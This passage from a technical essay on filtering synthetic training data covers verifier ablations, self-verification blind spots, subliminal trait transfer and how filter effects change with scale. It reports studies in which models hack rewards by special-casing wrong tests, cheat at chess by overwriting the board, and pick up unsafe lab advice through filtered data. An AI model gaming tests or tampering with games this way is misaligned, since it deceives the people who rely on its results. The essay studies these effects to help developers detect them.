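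Both arms used the same 1,000 prompts. One trained on the first image that Flow-GRPO generated for each prompt, and the other on the first image that an automatic checker accepted, from up to 32 attempts per prompt. The checker finds the objects in an image, counts them, and compares the positions of the boxes around them. Each arm had one image per prompt, so filtering can't have changed the mix of prompts or the amount of data.

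On 1,400 new prompts, the untrained model scored 56.8, the model trained on first draws 84.8, and the model trained on verified images 90.5. Verification added 5.7 points (95% interval 4.6 to 6.8), and the gain appeared with all eight seeds. Running eight seeds was practical because each training run took only about 13 minutes on two processors.

This is the expected result when the data comes from another generator. Flow-GRPO scores 85.4. Training on its unfiltered images brought the model almost exactly to that score, and filtering raised it further. In the one-number case, a filter should help most where the generator fails most. Flow-GRPO scored lower on counting (80.5) than on position (90.3), and verification added more on counting (8.0 points) than on position (3.4 points).

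Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different trained model and with a different generator, using three seeds each. Verification added 4.4 and 5.5 points. On broader public benchmarks the gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points, and the interval for one of them included zero. The verified arm needed at least eight images per prompt, and the study doesn't show whether training on all the images unfiltered would have done as well.

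### Blind spots that the writer and the filter share

Verification did harm in one part of the same study. The checker tests whether one object is "on top of" another by comparing the centers of their bounding boxes, so it accepts a cup floating above a table. Flow-GRPO was trained with a reward based on the same rule, and it often draws floating objects. On 200 prompts that require physical contact, the original SD3.5-Medium scored 94.0 and Flow-GRPO scored 77.3.

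The floating objects passed the filter and reached the trained model. To trace them, Wang and colleagues added 119 "on top of" prompts to the training set and tested each combination of two image sources and two verifiers. With Flow-GRPO's images, the box checker gave a contact score of 84.2, while a stricter verifier, which also used a separate vision-language model to check whether the objects touched, gave 89.9. With the original model's images, the stricter verifier did not improve the score. The box checker used the same crude rule in both cases, but it did harm only when the generator made the kind of mistake that the rule can't detect.

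Replacing 28%, 55% and 82% of the 119 good images with floating ones that the box checker had accepted lowered the contact score from 89.9 to 84.1, 81.8 and 76.1. At 82%, the bad images made up less than a tenth of the training set. The score on the 1,400 general prompts changed by a point at most, so the main benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

A model that writes, filters and trains on its own answers is especially prone to this problem, because the same gaps in its knowledge affect both its answers and its checks. Suppose a misconception leads a model to give the same wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time, while it gives the right answer 30% of the time and something else 10% of the time. When it checks its own work, it might accept the misconceived answer 90% of the time, the right one 40% and the others 10%. After filtering, 81% of the kept answers contain the misconception,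 up from 60%. Training on them makes the model more certain of its mistake, and repeated rounds can compound the error. The formula still holds, but *A* is now the chance that the model approves its own answer, which can rise without the model becoming more accurate.

Consistency checks have the same weakness. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 4 E2B write its own problems and answers from topic names alone, then reproduce each answer in a fresh context and again after the question was reworded. This catches careless errors and ambiguous questions, but a stable misconception would pass both tests. Another filter removed problems that the model already solved on every attempt, which the derivation supports because such problems give no push.

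In this system, unfiltered data raised the score by 5.2 points, the consistency check added 2.7, and removing solved problems added 2.3. The unfiltered data could help because a copy of the model that could see the written answer and its reasoning guided the copy that couldn't. The two copies had different information, so the cancellation didn't apply. With plain fine-tuning instead, on data in which three quarters of the answers were wrong, the model fell 4.4 points below its starting score. Other researchers may not get gains as large as Sick and colleagues did. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced two related methods and found weaker gains than their developers had reported.

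There is little direct evidence on how often language models approve their own mistakes during filtering. The findings in *Preference Leakage* about judges related to the generator suggest that the problem is common. Lee and Liang mention the risk but don't measure it. They do show that their model's checks contain useful information. As an alternative to training, they had the untrained model write up to eight answers to each test question and return one that passed the checks. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on a set of contest problems from 59.3% to 68.0%, so the checks must favor right answers. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B gained one point.

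A developer can run the same test before training anything, on a few hundred problems with known answers. If picking answers with the self-check doesn't raise accuracy, filtering the training data with it is unlikely to help. Reading the wrong answers that pass the self-check also shows whether they are scattered slips or a few repeated misconceptions.

### Controls for same-model data

The untrained model is the most important control, and it requires only one more evaluation. In Lee and Liang's coding results, the best filtered arm beat the unfiltered arm by 5.8 points, but 1.6 of those points came from the unfiltered arm falling below the untrained model. Comparing only the two arms would have overstated the benefit of the whole procedure. The untrained model should also run at its best temperature. Simple Self-Distillation improved Qwen3-30B-Thinking by 2.1 points over the untrained model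 at its recommended settings, but by only 1.1 points over the untrained model at its best-tuned settings.

An unfiltered arm on the model's own data is worth training, even though in theory it should have no effect. If it performs worse than the model before this training, the training recipe is harming the model, and a shorter run or a lower learning rate may help more than a filter. If it performs better, something other than the filter is improving the model, probably the sampling settings or a clean-up rule. To find out which, the developer can add a small arm sampled at a temperature of 1, with no truncation and nothing removed.

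To test whether the filter's effect depends on which model wrote the data, the developer can give another model the same prompts, apply the same filter, and train on each version. *Long Listening Thoughts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison with a model that answers questions about audio. The training data included deliberately wrong reasoning followed by a correction, and the wrong reasoning came either from the trained model itself or from a larger text model. Kim and colleagues preferred the larger model, partly because using one model's errors ties the data to that model's particular failures. In a small test, the larger model's errors led to scores 1.7 and 1.9 points higher on two benchmarks and 1.1 points lower on a third. In the full pipeline, the difference was at most 0.3 points. The study compared sources of error, not filters, but the result suggests that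 a model's own errors aren't always worse training material than another model's.

An outside verifier tests for shared blind spots, and it works best with a second generator, which makes four arms (two writers crossed with two verifiers), as in the study of floating objects. If the outside verifier helps only on the model's own data, the model's checks are missing the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. If it helps equally on both writers' data, it is just a better verifier. The tests should include the skills where the developer suspects a blind spot, since a general benchmark can hide one. As with graders, running code or checking against a known answer is safer than using another language model, which may have learned the same misconceptions from the same public text. A filter that reads only the text can also miss traits that pass from one model to another without any visible sign.

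## Traits that pass through a filter

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait of the model that generated its training data, even though the data seem unrelated to that trait. A filter that checks the text therefore has nothing to remove. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved owls. They asked it to continue short lists of random numbers and used a rule to discard every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, this copy named owls far more often than before. A control copy, trained on lists the model had written without the owl prompt,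 did not show this increase. They found the same kind of transfer when the training data was code or reasoning traces instead of numbers, and when the model that generated the data was malicious.

Their main experiments used GPT-4.1 models through an OpenAI fine-tuning service that is no longer available, so later researchers have repeated the work on open models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) had each generator write 30,000 lists, filtered them, and cut the remainder to 10,000. They confirmed the effect for animals and found larger effects for politicians. After training on lists from a Trump-admiring generator, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. However,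 training Qwen on the elephant, dog or tiger lists made it less likely to name that animal.

A stricter filter would probably not have helped. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish between lists from a generator with a trait and lists from the control, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. A filter checks one list at a time, but the signal may be a slight change in how often certain numbers appear across thousands of lists.

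*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced each number in the training lists with a random draw that preserved only the generator's number frequencies. In Pythia-160M, a very small open model, 40% to 92% of the trait transfer survived, compared with 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B. Earlier tests on bigger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. In larger models, the order of the numbers seems to matter more than their frequency.

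### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical argument applies to models that start from the same weights.

Suppose the generator differs from the starting model by a small change in weights, Δ, which gave it the trait. Let *J* describe how the output on some prompt responds to each weight, so the trait shifts the output on that prompt by *J*Δ. A trained model that starts from the same weights and takes one small step of size η toward the generator's output changes its own weights by

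η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The dot product of this step and the generator's change is η‖*J*Δ‖². It is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the trait didn't change the output on that prompt. Training a model to copy the generator on any prompt therefore moves it the same way the generator moved, or not at all. If the generator acquired its trait through a small gradient step, moving that way strengthens the trait.

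For example, suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its number output is *a* + *b*/2, and its fondness for owls is *b*. The generator's *b* is 1 higher than the trained model's, so its number output is 0.5 higher. To close that gap, the trained model moves each weight in proportion to the weight's effect on the number output, which raises *a* by 0.4 and *b* by 0.2. It has picked up a fifth of the generator's extra fondness for owls from numbers alone. In a model with a different base, the number output might be *a* − *b*/2. Closing the same gap would then raise *a* by 0.4 but lower *b*, the fondness for owls, by 0.2.

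The argument guarantees only the direction of the effect, and only for one small training step. It also assumes that the trained model copies the generator's exact outputs, whereas most pipelines train on sampled text. It doesn't cover a generator that gets its trait from a system prompt, because a prompt changes no weights. One explanation for that case is that the prompt shifts the generator's internal activations in a fixed direction, and training then builds the shift into the trained model's weights. The cancellation that protects a model trained on its own raw answers doesn't apply, because the prompt changed the generator's probabilities and the trained model isn't given the prompt.

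Tang and colleagues tested how much the two models need to share. They counted the runs in which the trained model preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did.

| Generator and trained model | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 |
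| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would rarely put more than about 5% of runs above every control, so some transfer happens even between unrelated models. This transfer is much weaker than between models with the same base, and the strongest cross-model results for Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the model's language ability. Using a different base therefore reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. However, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs when the trained model learned from the generator's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled text.

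### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Most experiments on open models used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small added set. For a weight matrix *W*, LoRA learns two thin matrices whose product, *BA*, is added to *W*. The rank is the maximum number of independent directions in *BA*. Full fine-tuning changes every weight.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B at many LoRA ranks on 10,000 number lists per animal. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the animal.

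| Trait | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 21.4 | 2.1 |

As LoRA rank increased, the effect rose and then fell, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. The rank-8 cat model named cats in 39.0% of answers under the default Qwen prompt it had trained with, but in 1.0% under a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. Switching off the added weights at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings.

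In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a much higher one under their LoRA settings. Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in transfer at the shared rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the rise disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 cat lists, the rank-1 model named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned model.

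Up to this point the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning remained. But when Feng and colleagues trained on 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned model and the LoRA models of every rank they tested acquired the preference strongly. High-rank models trained on 10,000 lists for 40 passes stayed below the level that 25,800 different lists had produced in two passes. Penalties that keep the weight changes small also let a rank-256 model acquire the trait about as strongly as a rank-8 one. Feng and colleagues suggest that the trait is a simple change to the model, and that anything that discourages memorizing single examples favors it.

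Other work supports the reply. Tang and colleagues saw transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained a vision-language model on 100,000 number lists per trait. The probability of the trait answer typically rose about 48-fold at rank 8 and about 31-fold at rank 256, and it rose in all 12 models at each rank.

The effect therefore does not seem to be an artifact of LoRA, but Nief and colleagues were right that it is fragile. Feng and colleagues reported each setup at the learning rate where the trait was strongest, so their figures show how much the data can transmit. A developer who tunes for a benchmark may see a weaker effect.

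A filter that cuts 50,000 examples to 30,000 may weaken a hidden trait just by shrinking the dataset, even if it can't detect the trait. To check for this, researchers can train a control model on 30,000 examples chosen at random from the original 50,000. If dataset size is the cause, the trait would weaken in that model too.

### The trait that arrives may be a neighbor

Most of these experiments test only for the trait that the researchers gave the generator. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) also tested for related traits. They used sets of 30 traits, such as 30 favorite colors, and for each trait they trained a model on data from a generator with that trait. They then measured how much each model's log probability had risen for each of the 30 answers, averaged over ten questions. Training on data from a generator whose favorite color was emerald could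 raise the log probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

They did this in 30 settings, varying the model, the kind of trait and the kind of data, and trained 900 models in total. In 678 of them (75%), some other trait gained more than the generator's own. In 508 (56%), at least one of the traits that gained more was closely related to the generator's, such as a color of similar hue. The generator's own trait still came first 222 times, compared with about 30 expected by chance. The same clustering of related traits appeared when the data were Python code or solutions to school mathematics problems.

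This is a problem for anyone who checks a dataset for only one suspected trait. A developer who worries that the generator flatters users, and tests only for flattery, could miss an increase in agreement with false statements. That example is a guess, because Zhao and Zhong studied only preferences such as colors, cities and animals. Nief and colleagues noticed something similar in their scoring. Models trained on wolf data often named the wolverine, which their program counted as a miss.

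According to *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices*, there is not yet a reliable way to predict which traits a training run will transmit. The kind of task matters too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new tasks it tried, but on a summarization task a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

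### Skills and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that are harder to instill than a fondness for owls, which is harmless and can be produced with a short prompt. They trained a generator to count letters in strings of words, had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, and removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling. A model with the same base, trained on the remaining answers, improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting. A control trained on the base model's answers to the same prompts, with the same settings and seed, scored 26.6%. When both the generator and the trained model used LoRA only on their attention layers, the trained model's score reached 59.8%.

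In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues adjusted the generator's internal activations until it tried to cheat in every game of chess against a strong engine. It could win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. The generator then wrote 100,000 number lists. Models trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before this training. Models trained on lists from an unadjusted generator, or from one with random adjustments, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

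The chess models learned from the generator's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. In another experiment, which taught a model to predict the output of an arbitrary mathematical function, the skill transferred only through such probabilities. The letter-counting experiment is closer to an ordinary pipeline because it used sampled text. It also shows that hidden transfer can raise a capability score, so a developer might credit the wording or difficulty of the synthetic examples for a gain that came from the generator's skill.

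### When the filter keeps only good behavior

In those experiments the training data had nothing to do with the trait. Filters are more often used on data about the behavior, to remove the bad examples.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one wrong test. To pass every test, the model had to special-case, which means writing code that returns the wrong expected answer for that particular input. This is a form of reward hacking, or gaming the score instead of doing the task. With a system prompt urging it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, the model special-cased 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, using an LLM judge and then a manual check that caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples with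 that system prompt removed.

The trained model hacked more than the original on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when the researchers left the urging prompt in the training examples. The filter was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the mismatch between the prompt used to generate the data and the prompt used in training.

The trait probably passed through the filter in the reasoning that came before the code, because the filter checked only the final code. Half of the kept examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. One example discussed a workaround for the incorrect expectations, then solved the problem properly.

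Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples to find out how much of this was subliminal. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In every model, though, training without the urging prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The effect was therefore not purely subliminal, although it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data. The study covers one coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. Training a model on the code without the reasoning would have tested the explanation more directly, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed with commenters that this would be worth doing.

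Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a similar result from an automated research system. The system trained Qwen3.5-9B to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, collected its answers to safety questions, and kept only those that a GPT-4o-based filter judged safe. A fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B trained on these answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% for Qwen3.5-9B without this training and 18.3% for a model trained on safe answers from an ordinary generator. In a parallel test, an image generator that preferred bananas produced pictures of fruit, and a filter removed every picture of a banana. A copy trained on the remaining pictures drew a banana as its favorite fruit 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the control.

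With the ordinary-generator control, this result is good evidence that the unsafe generator was the source, but it doesn't show whether the signal was invisible or the filter missed it. Feng and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an LLM judge was given the target preference and looked for even subtle signs of it. The preference still passed to the trained models, even those built on different base models. People and models that later read the filtered text could often identify the preference, so a better filter might have helped.

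Filtering doesn't always fail in this way. *Steering RL Training* studied reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the model could cheat. One method excluded every sample flagged as cheating from the weight updates. With a perfectly accurate detector, this kept cheating low, and the model coded at least as well as one trained where cheating was impossible. Filtering may have worked here because nothing had pushed the generator toward cheating beforehand, so the honest samples carried little trace of that tendency.

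### The arms that can reveal a hidden trait

Suppose a developer's generator often cheats, and the filter removes every example of cheating. The scores below are invented percentages, and all arms are the same size.

| Arm | Benchmark score | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60 | 10 |
| Filtered data | 66 | 30 |
| Random control from the same pool | 65 | 31 |
| Filtered data from a generator without the habit | 66 | 11 |
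| Filtered data from a generator with the habit but a different base | 66 | 14 |

The standard ablation compares the second and third rows and shows a one-point gain on the benchmark and almost no difference in cheating. A developer who measures only the benchmark never learns that cheating tripled. Measuring cheating in those two arms wouldn't reveal the increase either, because both contain the signal and it cancels out when they are compared. Running more seeds would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but it would still miss the increase.

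Comparing the trained model with the untrained one shows that something changed, but not why. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that trait preferences shift even after training on data from a generator with no special preference, and that the size of the shift depends strongly on how likely the trait was before training. Comparing with the arm without the habit accounts for such shifts, and in the table it puts the rise due to the generator at 19 points rather than 20.

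That arm is easy to build when the habit comes from a system prompt. The developer removes the prompt, generates new answers to the same questions, and applies the same filter. If the habit came from earlier fine-tuning, the developer can use the version of the generator from before that stage. That version will differ in more than the habit, since earlier versions of a model are usually weaker in other ways.

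The different-base arm helps to separate hidden signals from visible ones. In the table, cheating rises by only 4 points in that arm, so most of the 20-point rise depends on the shared base. Changing the generator would therefore help more than improving the filter. A rise of 18 points would have suggested that the text itself teaches cheating and that it is worth reading the kept examples more closely. The comparison requires a second generator that cheats as strongly as the first, and in practice that generator will also write differently.

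Azarbal and colleagues instead kept the data the same and changed which model they trained on it. This avoids both problems but requires a separate control for each model, because some models cheat more to begin with. With either method, the result is a matter of degree, because Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between unrelated models.

Paraphrasing the data with another model is a less reliable test. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that traits still passed through paraphrased data in many setups, so a trait that survives paraphrasing could be either hidden or visible in the data.

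The results of these arms also depend on how the developer measures the trait. Feng and colleagues recommend asking about a preference directly and also counting how often it appears in unrelated answers, such as short stories. Many of their models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, yet still mentioned the trained animal elsewhere. They also tracked the probability of the trait word, which changed before the sampled answers did. Nief and colleagues found that generating a new dataset changed the strength of transfer much more than changing the training seed. Each repeat should therefore start with a new pool, since a single dataset could by chance show little transfer from a generator that usually passes on the trait.

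## Whether the result holds for other models, budgets and rounds

Developers usually run filtering ablations on small models with modest datasets, because large runs cost too much to repeat. They then use the result to guide a run that may involve a much larger model, far more data, or several rounds in which each trained model generates the next one's training examples. A filter that performed better than the alternatives in the small test can perform worse under any of these conditions.

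### Larger models

The Open Thoughts project gives the clearest reason not to assume that a filtering result holds in other settings. The answer-filtering experiment that led Guha and colleagues to drop filtering used a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) and 31,600 examples per arm. They also trained a 7B and a 32B model on an earlier dataset and on its unverified version. The earlier dataset had 114,000 questions, mostly mathematics, with answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and kept only if they passed verification.

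| Trained model | Verified data | Unverified data | Effect of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.9 ± 0.6 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | −3.1 |
| 32B | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 62.1 ± 0.3 | +2.4 |

Verification seems to have hurt the small model and helped the large one. One guess is that the unverified set, which presumably includes the rejected answers, has more examples and more hard problems. A small model may need that extra training data, while a large one may already have the basic skills and gain more from clean reasoning.

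The reversal may be partly chance. The errors in the table come from testing each finished model several times, so they leave out variation between training runs. The reversal is a 5.5-point difference between two gaps, so it depends on four training runs. If changing the training seed typically moves a score by 1 point, the standard error of that difference is 2 points and the reversal is probably real. If it typically moves a score by 2 points, the standard error is 4 points and the reversal could easily be chance. The science scores are another reason for doubt. The verifier checked answers in mathematics, code and puzzles but not in science, yet science scores moved the most, falling 5.0 points at 7B and rising 3.2 at 32B.

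Showing that a filter's effect changes with model size takes twice as many runs per arm as showing an effect of the same size in one model, because it means comparing four averages instead of two. Few developers can afford that many runs at 32B. Guha and colleagues ran another test of verification, but only at 7B, with 16,000 coding examples. The model trained on examples that passed tests written by GPT-4o-mini scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, against 38.5 for one trained on a random sample. This agrees with the 7B row of the table but doesn't test the 32B row. Size can matter even more when a model filters its own data, since Lee and Liang's self-checks helped a 4B model far more than a 0.6B one.

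### Training settings that change the ranking

Small and large runs also tend to use different training settings. In the Open Thoughts project, the learning rate (the size of each weight update) rose in steps from 0.00001 for runs on fewer than 1,000 examples to 0.00008 for runs on more than 31,600, and the batch size rose from 32 to 512.

Changing the learning rate can change which data looks best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 recipes for pretraining data, including quality filters and deduplication rules. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each recipe with one standard learning rate, then a 1-billion-parameter model on each with settings tuned for that recipe. The two rankings were very different. Even for the smaller model, a web dataset gave better results than a more strictly deduplicated version at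 one learning rate and worse results at a slightly higher one.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the loss on held-out text changes by approximately

−η*a* + η²*c*/2

where *a* measures how well the training data's push on the weights agrees with the push that would lower the held-out loss, and *c* measures how sharply the loss curves upward in that direction. Suppose a loosely filtered dataset has *a* = 1 and *c* = 12, and a strictly filtered one has *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0094 on the loose set and 0.0078 on the strict one. At 0.1, it falls by 0.04 and 0.06, so the strict set wins.

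They recommend training the small models at a very low learning rate, where the first term determines the ranking. This raised the rank correlation with the tuned 1B models above 0.95. The change is easy to make, but they studied pretraining, and their largest models had only 1B parameters. It is unknown whether the change would help someone choose a filter for fine-tuning a 32B model, so tuning the learning rate separately for each arm is safer there.

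### Which rankings survived a change of size

Niklaus and colleagues found that some conclusions hold for other models. They ran most of their tests of rewritten web text by training a 1.2B-parameter model. One conclusion was that a generator needs about 1B parameters and gains little from more. To check it, they used generators of five sizes to rewrite text as mathematics problems, then trained models of four sizes on that text.

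| Generator | 500M trained model | 1.2B trained model | 2.9B trained model | 6.2B trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

The 270M generator came last at every trained model size, and the 1B generator came first or second. The order of the other generators varied. The 12B generator, for example, ranked fourth for the 1.2B model and first for the 2.9B and 6.2B models.

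A separate check of 72 runs compared plain web text with a half-and-half mix of web text and text rewritten as tables, using nine combinations of seeds at each of four model sizes. The rewritten text added 4.7 points for the smallest model and 5.2 for each of the other three, while the standard deviation between runs was between 0.16 and 0.49. This suggests that a gain of about 5 points is safe to extrapolate, but that the lead of a few tenths of a point that many filters give in a 1.2B model is not.

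Every model also trained on the same 21 billion tokens, which is 42 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 3 for the largest. A common rule of thumb is about 20. The study therefore varied model size without scaling the data to match, so its 6.2B model trained on less data than a real run of that size would use. It compared generators and rewriting styles, not filters.

### Why a strict filter loses its lead as the budget grows

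A strict filter is most useful while there are still good examples the model hasn't trained on. Once the training budget exceeds the number of examples the filter kept, the model trains on the same examples again, while a model trained on the whole pool still gets new ones.

A filter that improves accuracy at one training budget can reduce it at a larger one. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal et al., 2024) tested this on models that match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best-matched 10%. After 128 million training examples, which is ten passes over the filtered set or one over the pool, the model trained on the filtered set was 7.5 points more accurate. Beyond about 450 million examples, or 35 passes over the filtered set, the model trained on the unfiltered pool was more accurate.

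Their formal account begins with a standard formula for a model's error after it has seen *n* examples once each:

error = *a n*<sup>*b*</sup> + *d*

Here *d* is the error that no amount of data removes, *a* is a scale factor, and *b* is a negative number that describes the data's usefulness. The further *b* is below zero, the faster the error falls. Goyal and colleagues assume that repetition shrinks *b* by half every τ passes, so an example the model has already seen *k* times has a usefulness of

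*b* × (1/2)<sup>*k*/τ</sup>

Each further pass then multiplies the reducible part of the error by (*n*<sub>new</sub>/*n*<sub>old</sub>) raised to this weaker power.

Suppose a filter keeps 10 million examples from a pool of 100 million. Goyal and colleagues estimated *b* at −0.18 for the best tenth of their data and −0.14 for the whole pool. Suppose also that τ is two passes, *a* is 1, *d* is 0, and *n* is counted in millions. The first pass over the filtered set leaves an error of 10<sup>−0.18</sup>, or 66.1%. On the second pass, *b* weakens to −0.127, and doubling the number of examples multiplies the error by 2<sup>−0.127</sup>, or 0.916, which gives 60.5%.

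| Examples seen (millions) | Passes over the filtered set | Error, filtered | Error, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| 20 | 2 | 60.5% | 65.7% |
| 40 | 4 | 57.3% | 59.7% |
| 60 | 6 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 80 | 8 | 56.1% | 54.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 55.9% | 52.5% |

An ablation that stopped at 20 million examples would show the filter ahead by 5 points, but the full run at 100 million would show it behind by 3, even though the filter's choices are the same in both.

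The best threshold should therefore loosen as the budget grows. Goyal and colleagues predicted that, for their image models, keeping the top 10% was best up to about 100 million training examples, the top 20% up to about 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by theory. It analyses an imperfect filter that selects examples by difficulty and correctness, and derives sharp boundaries between conditions where a small selected set beats the full set and conditions where it loses. These boundaries depend on the amount and quality of data.

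How soon repetition matters depends mostly on the keep rate. With equal training steps, two passes over the full pool correspond to about three passes over the filtered set if the filter keeps 60% of the pool, and about 23 if it keeps 8.8%, as in KARL.

### Does the unfiltered pool always win in the end?

Two groups have carried this question into language models, with results that seem to conflict.

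Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample, and trained models of several sizes for up to 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the full sample. With a 15-million-parameter model, unfiltered text showed no sign of ever overtaking four of the five filters. At 330 million parameters and above, unfiltered text eventually beat all five, and it did so sooner in larger models. An ablation on only the smallest model would therefore have wrongly suggested that those four filters stay ahead in larger models. Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text could become the best choice for the whole archive at around 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations.

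Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) defend filtering in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared ten passes over a strictly filtered web dataset with one pass over the dataset it was filtered from, which was ten times larger. The filtered set gave better results at several training budgets, but only after they raised the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small and discourages memorization. The table shows how a 12.6B model scored when they trained it on a total of 252 billion tokens of filtered text, using fewer distinct tokens when it made more passes.

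| Passes over the data | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the usual weight decay, training for ten passes instead of one lowered the score by 0.061. With doubled weight decay, the ten-pass score was 0.027 below the best single-pass score. In an ablation that holds every training setting fixed for fairness, a drop caused by poor settings can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the filter.

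The two studies differ in how long they train on the unfiltered data. Fang and colleagues made only one pass through this larger dataset, so they compared their filtered set with data the model had barely used. Mohri and colleagues kept training until even the unfiltered data had repeated many times. Their strictest filter kept only about 14 million tokens, which a run of 100 billion tokens repeats about 7,000 times. Fang and colleagues expect heavy repetition to do worse when data is much scarcer than computing power.

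The result of Mohri and colleagues applies only weakly to verifiers. Web filters mostly remove text that a large model can recognise as different, such as spam or other languages. When Mohri and colleagues added random strings or documents with shuffled words to their sample, large enough models came close to matching their earlier performance, and even improved on it with the shuffled documents. However, Mohri and colleagues point out that false text that looks just like good text could do harm. They found little of it in Common Crawl, but wrong synthetic answers are often text of this kind.

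When a filtered synthetic set runs short, the developer can also generate more examples, so the model doesn't have to repeat any until good new prompts run out. This should raise the training budget at which an unfiltered pool overtakes the filtered one, though I know of no experiment that has measured by how much.

A developer can look for the trend with little compute by training the filtered and full-pool arms at three budgets, such as one, three and ten passes over the pool. If the filter's advantage shrinks each time the budget grows, it will probably disappear in a longer run.

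### How small errors compound over rounds

When a pipeline runs for several rounds, the filter's effects on one round's data carry over to the next round's. This can cause a loss of accuracy and variety called model collapse.

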